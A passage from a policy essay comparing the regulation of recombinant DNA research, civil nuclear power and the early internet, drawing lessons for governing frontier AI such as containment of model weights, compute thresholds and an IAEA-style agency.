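A second scale measured biological containment, the use of organisms that are unlikely to live outside the laboratory. At EK1, scientists had to use K-12, a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* that rarely colonises the human bowel. At EK2, they had to use a K-12 strain so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside. At EK3, they also had to confirm that the strain was safe by feeding it to animals.

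A researcher first assessed the possible danger of an experiment, then looked up the combination of containment levels it required. The assessment depended on factors such as whether the donor organism was harmful, how pure the DNA was, and whether the carrier and the host could survive in nature. DNA from primates required more protection than DNA from simpler animals because it was more likely to contain something that could affect people. NIH prohibited the experiments that seemed most hazardous, along with any deliberate release into the environment. A committee at the researcher's institution reviewed each project, and NIH reviewers checked it again. Anyone who broke the rules could lose their funding.

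The draft statement also shows why NIH wanted both kinds of containment. A disaster would take a series of events, each of which could happen only if the earlier ones had. For a hypothetical low-risk experiment, NIH supposed that a bacterium certainly carried foreign genes, had a 1 in 100 chance of escaping, a 1 in 10,000 chance of surviving its escape, and a 1 in a million chance of then establishing itself. Nobody could estimate the later steps, such as infecting someone and producing enough of a harmful protein, so NIH assumed that they would all occur:

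1 × 10⁻² × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹²

The one-in-a-trillion chance applies to a single bacterium. A litre of culture with a billion bacteria per millilitre holds a trillion of them, so on these assumptions one harmful event would be expected. If the strain met the EK2 standard, the chance of survival would fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million, making the whole chain 10,000 times less likely. These figures were illustrations, and NIH acknowledged that for many experiments nobody could give specific probabilities. Still, they suggest that using a weaker bacterium could protect people at least as well as improving physical containment.

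Compliance was cheap for most low-risk work, but costs rose with the level of risk. Moderate-risk research required roughly one $5,000 cabinet for every three workers, and new ventilation could cost $200 per square foot. A facility with two small laboratories at P4, the highest containment level, would cost about $750,000, and fewer than 30 facilities in the country could potentially meet that standard. NIH accepted that some permitted experiments would have to wait for laboratories or approved bacterial strains.

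### Cambridge and Congress

The guidelines bound only laboratories with NIH support. Other federal agencies soon adopted them for the research they funded, and most companies complied voluntarily, but some politicians wanted further action.

In the summer of 1976, Mayor Alfred Vellucci of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held public hearings on Harvard University's plan for a P3 laboratory. The city council asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to suspend work at the two higher containment levels while a board of residents who were not specialists in the research studied the risk. After months of testimony, the board concluded that the research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some further safeguards. In February 1977, the council passed an ordinance that made the guidelines and safeguards binding on everyone in the city, regardless of who funded the work. The case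 shows that lay people given a say over research they do not fully understand may still allow it.

*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a brief for the US Congress (Johnson, 1982), describes federal bills from 1977 and 1978 that ranged from a complete moratorium, pending a study of the risks, to licences for researchers and laboratories. Two major bills, S. 1217 in the Senate and H.R. 11192 in the House, got through committee, but neither reached the floor. A more modest bill in 1980 would have required people outside the NIH system to notify the government of their work, but Congress took no action on it. Johnson notes that several states and localities passed their own rules, so the National Library of Medicine's statement that none of the proposed legal controls became law is true only of the federal ones.

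Congress never created a licensing system. NIH had warned in 1976 that legislation would be slow to pass and hard to change, while the containment rules would "surely require timely revision". This argument suited NIH, which wanted to keep control of the subject, but events over the next five years supported it.

### Loosening the rules

By 1978 NIH had concluded that the original guidelines were unnecessarily restrictive. It reissued them on 22 December of that year with a formal procedure for amendment. Anyone's proposed change had to appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, at least 30 days before a meeting of the advisory committee. The committee then discussed it in public, and the NIH director decided. Several changes followed:

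- In January 1980 NIH lowered the physical containment for some experiments with K-12, the strain that about 80% of studies used. Many researchers now had to notify only their local committee.
- In November 1980 it lowered the requirements for other host cells.
- In July 1981 it exempted research with K-12 and a few other hosts from the guidelines.
- In April 1982 it issued another version, which remained mandatory for institutions with NIH funding and kept advance review for certain experiments.

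The evidence on K-12 was quite good. Specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 and judged it very unlikely that foreign DNA could turn this strain into the cause of an epidemic. NIH scientists then tried to produce an infection in a P4 laboratory. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into K-12 and gave the living bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. In results published in 1979, bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not infect the animals. By then, laboratories had worked with recombinant organisms for several years without a known case of illness from one.

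This evidence existed partly because the guidelines let research continue. A complete ban would have prevented any harm from the experiments, but it would also have kept scientists from learning how dangerous they were. Containment let scientists test a suspected hazard while limiting the harm if the suspicion proved right, which is very close to what Collingridge meant by a corrigible decision. The control cost was also low. NIH could move a type of experiment from P3 to P2 by changing a document, although an institution that had already paid for a P3 laboratory could not recover the money.

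Monitoring was the weak point. Researchers had to report serious illnesses and accidents, but in 1976 they had no simple, general way to detect an escaped organism among the many similar ones in nature. If a fragment of DNA caused cancer, the evidence might take years to appear. An escaped organism that survived would also keep multiplying after the experiments stopped. NIH could relax a rule that was too strict far more easily than it could reverse the consequences of one that was too lax, which was a good reason to start with strict rules.

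Revision was also slower than the list of changes suggests. NIH first published proposed revisions in September 1977, and the new guidelines took effect fifteen months later. Fredrickson, the NIH director, had promised continuous review when he issued the original guidelines, but they contained no procedure for amendment. Adding one seems to have helped, because later changes came much faster.

### How favourable were the conditions?

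Few technologies start out as easy to control as recombinant DNA was. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded the vast majority of projects, so it could enforce its rules without new legal powers. When it announced the guidelines, it planned to send them to all of its roughly 25,000 grantees and contractors (NIH, 1976). Researchers in the field also knew one another and were used to review by NIH committees. For these reasons, Parson treats hazards that arise from research itself as unusually easy to control in *Social Control of Technological Risks*.

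Commercial interest was not yet much of an obstacle to limits in 1975, when Berg and colleagues could still write that the new techniques had no practical application. This changed while the guidelines were in force. *The Patenting of Recombinant DNA Research Inventions Developed Under DHEW Support* (National Institutes of Health, 1977) shows that NIH was working out a patent policy by November 1977. In June 1980 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that inventors could patent living things made by genetic engineering. Commercial interest and reassuring evidence grew over the same years, so their effects on the rules are hard to separate.

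The scientists also chose who would discuss the problem. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues write in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* that they invited mainly people doing or planning the research and experts on its hazards. They counted 155 participants, including 21 journalists. The organisers taped the sessions but wanted the academy to forbid copying the tapes. NIH later opened the process somewhat. In December 1978 it added fourteen members, six of them non-biologists, to the advisory committee.

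Asilomar's recommendations dealt only with safety, but its programme included a session on ethical and legal concerns, so the common complaint that the meeting ignored ethics is a little unfair. NIH likewise acknowledged in 1976 that similar techniques might one day alter human heredity, and left the question for wider discussion.

The omission of weapons was more serious. The Asilomar summary does not mention them, and in June 1982 the NIH committee voted against adding a ban on using recombinant DNA to develop them, reasoning that the 1972 international convention already prohibited such weapons. The Soviet Union had joined that convention but was secretly running a large biological weapons programme that used genetic engineering. Containment levels protect against accidents by people who want to follow the rules, but do very little about anyone else.

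### Did the limits do any good?

Several of those who had called for caution came to think the rules went too far. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, soon publicly regretted it and attacked the guidelines as a waste of effort on an imaginary danger. David Baltimore had also signed the letter and helped organise Asilomar. In April 1981 he and Allan Campbell proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code, with no penalties for breaking it. A working group refused to go that far, and in February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 to keep the guidelines mandatory.

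Berg remained more positive. According to the National Library of Medicine, he thought the technology's later success may owe much to this early caution. The Library adds that the scientists' conduct helped to calm public fears. This would have been a benefit even if the research posed no biological danger, because a frightened Congress might have passed one of the 1977 bills.

The historian Susan Wright gave a less flattering account in *Molecular Politics* (1994), arguing that scientists had defined the issue narrowly, as a technical problem of containment, and that competition and industrial interests were a major reason the limits were relaxed. J. Benjamin Hurlbut, another historian, has long objected to the lesson many people take from Asilomar, that law inevitably lags behind science and so scientists should decide first which risks matter. His objection also applies to Thierer's pacing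 problem, because anyone who says the law is lagging assumes that technology should set the pace.

The absence of a disaster cannot settle the dispute, because there would also have been none if the limits had been pointless or if, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* allows, the scientists had taken a dangerous step and been lucky. The years after 1981 are more informative. Once NIH had exempted most K-12 research, laboratories did a great deal of it without the feared epidemics, so the original limits on that work were probably stricter than necessary. This tells us little about the experiments that NIH had prohibited.

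Even so, the 1974 moratorium looks reasonable. It lasted about seven months and covered a few types of experiment, at a time when nobody had data on the hazards. The critics have a stronger case about the years after 1977, when specialists had largely stopped worrying about K-12 but researchers still had to follow most of the rules written for it.

About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the first meeting. Their agenda included subjects that meeting had set aside, such as biological weapons, AI in biology, and organisms intended for release. Participants also debated "mirror life", hypothetical organisms that immune systems might fail to recognise because their molecules are mirror images of the usual biological ones. Many scientists now argue that nobody should create such organisms, because they fear that a single failure of containment could be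 irreversible. This position is stricter than the one that prevailed in 1975.

### What carried over to frontier AI in 2023

Few organisations could develop frontier AI in 2023, and a similar limit had been one of the main advantages in regulating recombinant DNA. An AI regulator would have had far fewer companies to watch than NIH had laboratories. Experts had also raised the alarm before a catastrophe, much as Berg and his colleagues did.

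The scientists who called for a pause in 1974 asked colleagues to join them in giving up experiments of their own, and everyone did. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, the companies training the largest AI models carried on. The results may have differed because no public agency funded the companies' work, so no official could stop a project by withdrawing a grant, and because the commercial stakes were already enormous.

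AI models were also harder to contain. Keeping a model on a company's own servers was something like physical containment, but nobody had an equivalent of the weakened bacterium, a model that would stop working if it escaped. LLaMA's weights, for example, worked on other people's computers. Training models to refuse dangerous requests was the nearest substitute, but it was unreliable. The main danger also came from deliberate misuse, which the NIH guidelines were never meant to prevent.

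AI developers could not sort their projects by hazard as biologists had. The NIH categories involved a lot of guesswork, but a biologist at least knew which organism the DNA came from and which host would receive it. A developer planning a training run in 2023 could judge its hazard by little more than the amount of computation. Tests on the finished model could supply some of the missing knowledge, and regulators could then have loosened or tightened the rules as results came in. The rules would have had to change faster than the NIH guidelines, whose first revision took fifteen months from proposal to effect, about twice as long as DeepMind needed to produce a rival to GPT-3.

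## Civil nuclear power: a design fixed early and rules that became hard to loosen

Both sides of the argument about early AI rules cite civil nuclear power. People who want early control point to the 1950s and 1960s, when the US government promoted one family of reactors and utilities bought dozens of them without knowing what they would cost. In the following decades, safety requirements accumulated, new orders stopped and coal plants kept polluting the air, which is the period cited by those who fear early control. The haste of the 1950s and 1960s made these later problems worse.

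### How light water became the standard

A reactor splits uranium atoms to make heat, and a coolant carries the heat away to produce steam. Light-water reactors use ordinary water as the coolant. Engineers in the 1950s also tried heavy water (in which the hydrogen atoms carry an extra neutron), liquid sodium, gases and organic liquids.

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) paid for much of this work. In 1955 it began a programme that helped utilities build demonstration plants of many types, according to *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), a history of the industry for the US Department of Energy. A plant with an organic coolant at Piqua, Ohio, did not sustain a chain reaction until two years after it was completed. A sodium-cooled plant at Hallam, Nebraska, had so many equipment failures and delays that the AEC gave up on the design in 1964. Gillespie and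 colleagues conclude that the alternatives failed mainly because light-water reactors proved cheaper and more reliable in these trials.

The economist Robin Cowan, in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), offers a different explanation, which he calls technological lock-in. If every plant built makes the next one better or cheaper, the design that starts first can take the whole market, even if a rival would eventually have been better. Light water started first because the US Navy had developed it heavily for submarines. The two explanations are compatible, because the AEC was comparing a design with naval funding to others without it. Its trials could show which reactor was ready, but not which would have been best after equal development.

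Sales then grew faster than experience with the plants. In 1963 General Electric began offering complete plants under fixed-price "turnkey" contracts, and Westinghouse followed. Utilities bought 14 plants this way, and both manufacturers lost heavily on them. The offers ended in mid-1966, but many utilities took the low prices as a guide to what later plants would cost. Over the next year and a half, utilities ordered 44 more and bore the risk of cost overruns themselves.

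Oyster Creek in New Jersey, the first full-scale plant that a utility ordered with purely private money, began operating in late 1969, six years after the order. By then about 45 utilities had ordered or built nuclear plants. Orders had reached 70 gigawatts, equal to 70 reactors of 1,000 megawatts each, before the first full-scale commercial plants were running. Because of these long lead times, one of Collingridge's warning signs, the first real evidence about cost arrived after most of the industry had committed itself.

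### The agency with two jobs

Nuclear power had begun under very strict control. A 1946 law gave the federal government a monopoly on fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction), made almost all information about reactors secret and ruled out nuclear patents. Congress loosened these controls in 1954 so that private companies could build power plants. According to the *History* published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later replaced the AEC as regulator, the new law made the AEC responsible for both encouraging nuclear power and regulating its safety. The AEC tried to protect the public without regulating so heavily that it would hold back the industry.

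The Fermi plant near Detroit shows how these duties could conflict. It was a fast breeder reactor, a type designed to produce more fuel than it uses. An experimental breeder had suffered a core meltdown in 1955, and the AEC's safety advisers wanted more research on a second experimental breeder. The AEC's contract with the Detroit utility nevertheless took effect before the licensing hearings finished. Fermi started up in 1963 and suffered a partial meltdown in 1966.

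In the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, Congress also limited what a plant's owner could owe after an accident. It did so because Westinghouse and General Electric had testified that they would not sell commercial reactors without such protection. The government added $500 million to the roughly $60 million of cover that private insurers were offering, and the total became the limit on liability. Congress meant the limit to be temporary but has renewed it ever since.

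Gillespie and colleagues report estimates of this protection's value, in 2010 dollars. One is $233 billion for 1959 to 1990, and another is $39.7 billion for 1959 to 1999. The lowest, about $14 billion through 2005, is still more than the $12.7 billion the AEC is known to have spent on civilian reactor research between 1954 and 1972. The estimates differ so much because they depend on the frequency and cost of accidents that have hardly ever happened.

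The cap alone did not persuade private electric companies to build reactors, which they still thought too expensive after 1957, according to EBSCO, a publisher of reference works. The turnkey offers changed their minds. But the cap left the public carrying much of the risk of a design that the same government was promoting, the kind of favour to one technology that Collingridge's approach warns against.

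### Why later reactors cost so much more

New technologies usually become cheaper with practice, but American reactors became more expensive. Gillespie and colleagues calculate that plants begun in 1974 and 1975 cost on average 440% more, after inflation, than plants begun in 1966 and 1967.

The political scientist Roger Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, describes construction costs rising from about $1,000 per kilowatt in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 for plants completed after 1979, the year of the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The second figure is close to the peak, and typical costs were lower. According to Gillespie and colleagues, the average for General Electric reactors rose from $1,363 to $5,971 after the accident, and for Westinghouse reactors from $1,454 to $4,094. All these figures are in 2010 dollars and are "overnight" costs, which exclude interest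 during construction.

Plants also took longer to build. Pielke writes that American plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months, while by the late 1970s the same types routinely took 150 to 200.

After Three Mile Island the NRC required changes to reactors that were already running or half built. A change during construction costs far more than the new part. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics office, examined the problem in 1986 and suggested several reasons:

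- A redesign needs extra material and labour.
- Additional workers may come only at higher wages.
- Interruptions leave crews idle or in the wrong place.
- Long delays lower morale, so people get less done.

The EIA attributed three quarters of the rise in costs to the use of more labour, materials, equipment and land. Of the factors it tested, building time had the strongest link with cost.

The size of the reactors also mattered. Manufacturers expected larger units to be cheaper per kilowatt, and the EIA found that they would have been if they had taken no longer to build. With other factors held constant, its estimates amount to

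cost per kW ∝ size^(−0.569) × (building time)^(1.210)

building time ∝ size^(0.732)

Substituting the second relation into the first gives an overall exponent of −0.569 + 1.210 × 0.732, or about 0.32. Doubling a reactor's size would cut the cost per kilowatt by about a third if the building time stayed the same. But the building time would grow by about two thirds, so the cost per kilowatt would rise by about 25%. Collingridge had warned about this kind of diseconomy of scale. The estimates are rough because at least 26 plants, including some of the slowest to build, were not yet operating when the EIA did its analysis.

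### How much of the rise did regulation cause?

Gillespie and colleagues say their data cannot separate regulation from the other causes. The AEC's safety role passed to the independent NRC under a 1974 law, and the NRC's requirements probably added to costs. But reactors were growing larger and more complex in the same years, and many buyers were inexperienced. Of the 61 utilities that owned nuclear plants, 31 had only one reactor, and only seven managed their own construction.

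The timing gives some support to those who blame regulation. A chart that the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) published with Pielke's article shows costs and building times both climbing steeply for the reactors under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident. But utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors after 1975, four years before the accident, which weakens the popular story that it ended the building of new plants. Demand for electricity had grown by 7.4% a year before the 1973 oil embargo, but growth averaged only 2.9% from 1975 to 2000. Many of the plants on order no longer made economic sense.

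France's state-owned utility built a series of nearly identical 900-megawatt reactors. According to Pielke, each typically took 65 to 90 months to build, and costs increased only modestly. Costs rose more when France moved to new, more complex designs. France had safety rules too, so the existence of regulation cannot explain the American record. A more plausible explanation is that requirements changed for dozens of different plants halfway through construction, a problem that resulted partly from the rush of orders in the 1960s.

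In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) collected cost data for 349 reactors in seven countries and found that cost trends varied greatly by country, period and experience. South Korea was still building reactors for about $2,000 per kilowatt, in 2010 dollars, long after American costs had passed that level. If Lovering and colleagues are right, nothing in nuclear technology itself forces costs up. Two of the three worked for the Breakthrough Institute, which favours nuclear power.

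Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, object that overnight costs are incomplete and misleading. The objection matters because overnight costs leave out interest, which grows with every year of delay. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that two recent reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia would cost about $8,000 per kilowatt overnight and nearly twice that with financing. Outsiders have also been unable to verify most of South Korea's cost figures. The Korean record therefore makes it likely that reactors can be built without runaway costs, but it can't show how much American regulation added to the cost.

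### Counting the dead

In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson treats nuclear power as one of the successes of risk management. He accepts that nobody can reliably calculate the chance of a rare failure in such a complicated system. But a small number of competent organisations run the plants, engineers can build in several layers of protection, and hardly anyone opposes strict safety in principle. He calls this embedded precaution and allows that there may be too much of it.

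| Cause | Deaths, as Parson gives them |
|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | None projected |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | About 35 soon afterwards, and about 4,000 projected from cancer |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Almost none projected from radiation, and about 50 from the evacuation |
| US coal power, 2004 | 23,600 in one year |
| US coal power, 2010 | 13,200 in one year |

The Fukushima evacuation figure comes from a 2013 United Nations report and now looks much too low. Fukushima Prefecture has since attributed more than 2,300 deaths to the hardships that followed the disaster, many of them among old people who had to leave their homes or hospitals. If evacuation caused most of these deaths, it killed far more people than the radiation did.

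Parson imagines replacing every American coal plant with Soviet reactors of the Chernobyl type, and says the country could then have up to three Chernobyls a year and still save thousands of lives. The saving would be smaller than that by 2010 figures, because three Chernobyls would kill about 12,100 people, only about 1,100 fewer than coal killed that year. It would be much larger against the 2004 figure. An earlier United Nations estimate put Chernobyl's eventual toll at 10,000, and at that rate two accidents a year would kill more people than coal did in 2010. These death counts also leave out the abandoned towns and land. Still, nobody expects accidents anywhere near that often, so the comparison strongly favours nuclear power.

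The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths worldwide between 1971 and 2009 by replacing fuels that pollute the air. Writing about plants that were never built, Winter and Bullock (2026) claim in *Radical Optionality* that regulatory barriers to nuclear power have probably led to hundreds of thousands of deaths, but they cite no study for this in the text.

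Coal plants generated about 1,850 terawatt-hours in the United States in 2010, so 13,200 deaths comes to about 7 per terawatt-hour. A thousand-megawatt reactor running 90% of the time produces nearly 8 terawatt-hours a year, and would have prevented about 56 deaths a year if it replaced coal. By this rough calculation, a hundred such reactors would have prevented about 170,000 deaths over thirty years. The size of the claim is therefore plausible, but only if lighter rules would have led to a hundred or more extra reactors, which slow demand and high interest rates make doubtful. Part of the loss also came from regulating coal too little, since tighter controls helped cut yearly deaths from coal by more than 10,000 between 2004 and 2010.

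### Fifty years to change course

Biologists had evidence within about five years that the first rules on recombinant DNA were too strict. Nuclear regulators could not expect such evidence, because serious accidents are rare. Suppose a country runs 100 reactors for 20 years without a serious accident. Those 2,000 reactor-years rule out, with 95% confidence, only accident rates above about 1 in 670 per reactor-year. They tell a regulator almost nothing about whether the true rate is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. Smaller failures provide more information, as Parson points out, but they rarely prove that a particular safeguard is unnecessary.

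Incentives also made the rules hard to loosen. People would blame the NRC for an accident, but hardly anyone would blame it for a plant that a utility never ordered. Once orders had stopped, few companies had a reason to fight for easier licensing. In 1954, by contrast, both the government and industry wanted power plants, and Congress loosened the strict controls it had set only eight years earlier.

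Serious attempts at correction came in the 2000s, when the NRC began offering a combined licence, which let a company get permission to build and operate a reactor at the same time. At the peak it was reviewing applications for 28 new units. Many applicants then suspended or withdrew their plans as natural gas became cheap. By 2015, electricity from a new gas plant was estimated to cost half as much as electricity from a new nuclear one.

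In July 2024 President Biden signed the ADVANCE Act, which reduced fees for companies seeking to license advanced reactors. It also ordered the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. In May 2025 President Trump went further with Executive Order 14300, which gave the NRC 18 months to decide on applications for new reactors and until November 2026 to finish a complete revision of its regulations. The NRC must also reconsider its assumption that every dose of radiation, however small, adds to the risk of cancer.

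These reforms came 45 years after Three Mile Island and about half a century after construction costs began to rise sharply. Nobody yet knows whether they will make reactors cheaper, since no utility has completed a power plant under the revised rules. They also carry a risk familiar from the AEC era, because a government eager for new reactors is again pressing the regulator to approve them.

### Power plants, weapons and an atomic agency for AI

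Winter and Bullock want governments to build up their capacity to regulate AI while restricting little for now. They accept that the case against overregulating power plants looks strong in hindsight, but argue that it doesn't apply to nuclear weapons. Hardly anyone, even among firm believers in free markets, would let private citizens buy unlimited warheads. If AI becomes as important to military power as nuclear fission did, they argue, some regulation will be unavoidable, and governments should be competent at it. They add that detailed rules on nuclear weapons would probably have been foolish before anyone was developing the weapons.

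Their reasoning is sound, but it depends on AI having such military importance, which they do not claim to prove. AI also lacks the physical distinction between civilian and military material that helps with nuclear technology. American power plants run on low-enriched uranium, which would need much more enrichment to be usable in a bomb. With a general-purpose model, the same weights that help a chemistry student might also help someone make a weapon.

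In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that the most powerful AI projects would eventually need an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and in June António Guterres, the United Nations Secretary-General, spoke favourably of the idea. The IAEA too has two jobs, promoting peaceful nuclear energy and checking that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

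The IAEA was founded in 1957, twelve years after the first atomic bombs, when three countries already had nuclear weapons. The United States had proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Countries without nuclear weapons began to accept inspection of all their nuclear material as a general obligation only under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970.

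IAEA inspectors compare a country's records with what they find. They count fuel assemblies, weigh containers, take samples, and use seals and cameras to detect any movement between visits. They watch for the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, which is roughly enough for one bomb. Their powers depend on agreements with each country. The five weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept inspection only voluntarily, and the agency can report a violation to the UN Security Council but cannot punish one. Inspectors missed much of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War. The agency responded in 1997 with a stronger agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but only in countries that accept it.

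Even this imperfect system relies on the physical properties of nuclear material. Plutonium and enriched uranium are scarce, take large plants to produce and give off radiation, and inspectors can weigh them. Removing 8 kilograms from a store leaves it 8 kilograms short, whereas copying an AI model's weights leaves the original unchanged, and the copy fits on ordinary storage devices.

The closest equivalent in AI is hardware. Advanced chips are countable, and the data centres that train frontier models use too much electricity to hide easily. An inspector could therefore learn how much computation a site can perform and, with the developer's cooperation, might confirm how much was used to train a particular model. Such inspections would suit a compute threshold quite well, but they would be of little use once a model's weights had leaked, because running a model takes far less hardware than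 training one.

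## The early internet: deliberate restraint in the 1990s and what it fixed in place

People who want governments to wait often cite the internet, which grew enormously after the United States left it largely unregulated in the 1990s. Winter and Bullock argue that this hands-off approach looks better in hindsight than a 1990s law that tried to anticipate home copying of music. But American restraint was itself an early legal choice. Between February 1996 and July 1997, Congress limited the liability of online services, the Supreme Court struck down the main federal restriction on online speech, and President Clinton told federal agencies to let private companies lead.

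### Section 230

In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an online service with about two million subscribers, could be liable for a user's claim that a brokerage firm had committed fraud. Prodigy removed offensive posts, so the court treated it like a newspaper that chooses what to print. Four years earlier, another court had cleared CompuServe, a rival that did not review what its users posted. Together the rulings gave services a reason to stop moderating.

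Congress responded with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, enacted on 8 February 1996. Its heading in the U.S. Code, *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, reflects that purpose. Under the main clause, no provider or user of an "interactive computer service" counts as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. Another clause protects providers that in good faith remove material they consider objectionable.

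Kenneth Zeran's lawsuit shows how far Section 230's protection goes. In April 1995, days after the Oklahoma City bombing, an anonymous user of America Online (AOL) advertised T-shirts with jokes about the attack and gave Zeran's home telephone number. Zeran had nothing to do with the advertisement. He received death threats and complained to AOL, but more such posts appeared, and he later sued the company for being slow to act. A federal appeals court rejected his claim in November 1997. Section 230 bars courts from treating an interactive computer service as the publisher of what someone else wrote, and the court held that deciding whether to remove a post is a publisher's job. AOL was protected even though Zeran had told it about the posts. It would not have been protected if one of its employees had written the advertisement. Zeran could have sued the author, but nobody ever identified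 that person.

The shield does not cover federal crimes, copyright and other intellectual property, or communications privacy law. It does preempt inconsistent state laws, meaning that federal law overrides them and nobody can bring a claim under them. Congress also declared a policy of keeping the online market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation".

### The Supreme Court and the White House

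The rest of the Communications Decency Act was much less permissive. Anyone who knowingly sent "indecent" material to a minor, or displayed "patently offensive" material where minors could see it, faced up to two years in prison. The Supreme Court struck down these provisions on 26 June 1997 in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union*. The Court found that the terms were vague, that most websites had no affordable way to check a visitor's age, and that the law would have suppressed much speech that adults had a right to exchange. It also noted that Congress had added the provisions without holding hearings.

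Congress had passed the penalties and the liability shield together, but only the shield survived intact. In 1998 Congress tried a narrower law, with fines of up to $50,000 for commercial websites that exposed minors to harmful material, but courts blocked it and it never took effect. It took until June 2025 for the Supreme Court to uphold a state law, passed in Texas, that makes pornography sites check their visitors' ages.

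Five days after the 1997 ruling, the White House released *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, the work of 18 federal agencies under Clinton's adviser Ira Magaziner. According to *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997), a law firm's newsletter, Magaziner described it as a government commitment not to act. Clinton formalized that commitment in a directive printed in the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1997), ordering the heads of executive agencies to follow the framework's principles in any action on electronic commerce.

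The framework argued mainly from the pacing problem. It said business models had to change so quickly that regulations were "likely to be outmoded by the time they are finally enacted", especially if they named particular technologies. The White House preferred to monitor experiments with new electronic payment systems case by case, but accepted that consumers might eventually need government protection.

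The White House did, however, want to act at once on tariffs. It asked other countries to declare the internet tariff-free "before vested interests form to protect those tariffs", which is Collingridge's point about entrenchment applied to a tax. Members of the World Trade Organization agreed in 1998 not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, and they kept renewing that promise for more than 25 years. Congress also passed a three-year ban on taxing internet access in 1998, extended it several times and made it permanent in 2016. Both measures began as temporary, but people came to depend on them.

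The restraint was also selective. The White House wanted stronger copyright protection around the world, and it promoted encryption with "key recovery", which would let the authorities obtain the key to a coded message.

### Growth and new firms

The White House predicted in 1997 that internet commerce could reach tens of billions of dollars by the turn of the century. That was about right, since American online retail sales were a little under $30 billion in 2000, according to the Census Bureau. By 2023 they exceeded $1.1 trillion.

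New firms accounted for much of this growth. *Section 230* (2025), a short defence of the law by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, lists Yelp, Etsy and Reddit, all started in 2004 or 2005, among the services the law protects. A new company that carries thousands of posts from strangers cannot check every one, and a single defamation suit could ruin it even if it won.

It is harder to show that growth needed a shield as broad as Section 230. In 2000 the European Union (EU) protected companies that host other people's material, but only until they learned that it was illegal. Zeran might have had a claim under that rule. The United States adopted a similar rule for copyright in 1998, under which a service keeps its protection if it removes infringing material after a complaint. YouTube grew up under the copyright rule despite having to handle complaints. The American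 record is good evidence against making services answer for everything their users post, but much weaker evidence against requiring them to respond to complaints like Zeran's.

### A law for the wrong machine

The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 is the standard example of an early rule based on a wrong guess. Authors Alliance's *I Made You a Mixtape (Secs. 1001–1010)* (2026), a history by a non-profit that represents authors, begins with Sony's introduction of digital audio tape in 1987. Unlike cassettes, digital tapes could be copied repeatedly without losing quality, and record companies feared that people would stop buying music.

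Congress adopted a compromise:

- Every digital audio recorder had to contain a system that let people copy an original recording but not make further copies from the copy.
- Manufacturers and importers paid 2% of a recorder's price into a fund for musicians, songwriters, record companies and publishers, with a minimum of $1 and a maximum of $8.
- Consumers could copy music for private, noncommercial use without facing a copyright suit.

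These duties applied only to machines whose recording function was mainly for copying music. A personal computer records all kinds of data, so it was exempt. Once computers could write to blank discs, people had little reason to buy a dedicated recorder. According to Authors Alliance, five blank discs made for music recorders cost about as much as fifty made for computers, although the discs were physically the same.

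The record companies then tried to apply the Act to the Rio, a portable player that held about an hour of music copied from a computer. A federal appeals court rejected the attempt in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc* (O'Scannlain, 1999). The Act covered copies made from an object that contained only sounds and material incidental to them, so it did not cover copies from a hard drive, which also contains programs. The lower court had worried that exempting hard drives would let any recorder escape the rules by passing music through a computer. The appeals court accepted that this might be true, but said the Act seemed "expressly designed to create this loophole".

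Royalties soon dwindled. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Financial Statement for Compulsory Licenses*, the Act brought in $3.7 million for 2001. Auditors found no royalties in fiscal years 2023 and 2024, and the Library of Congress' *Statutory Licensing Fiduciary Assets* (2025) records only $155,000 left in the fund.

Congress knew about personal computers when it passed the Act. Millions of people already owned them in 1992, and a Senate report from that year, which O'Scannlain quotes, explained why the Act would leave them out. But Congress failed to foresee that cheap disc writers and compressed music files would make them the main machines for copying music, and the Act contained no procedure for changing the definition once that happened. So it isn't quite right to blame the failure on a Congress that "didn't do its homework", as Authors Alliance does, or to say that the arrival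 of the personal computer made the law obsolete, as Winter and Bullock do.

The mistake did little damage, though, because the rule was narrow. If the Act had covered computers, manufacturers might have had to build copy controls into every one, and the mistake would have done far more damage. So the Act is a better argument against broad technical mandates than against early rules in general.

### What became hard to change

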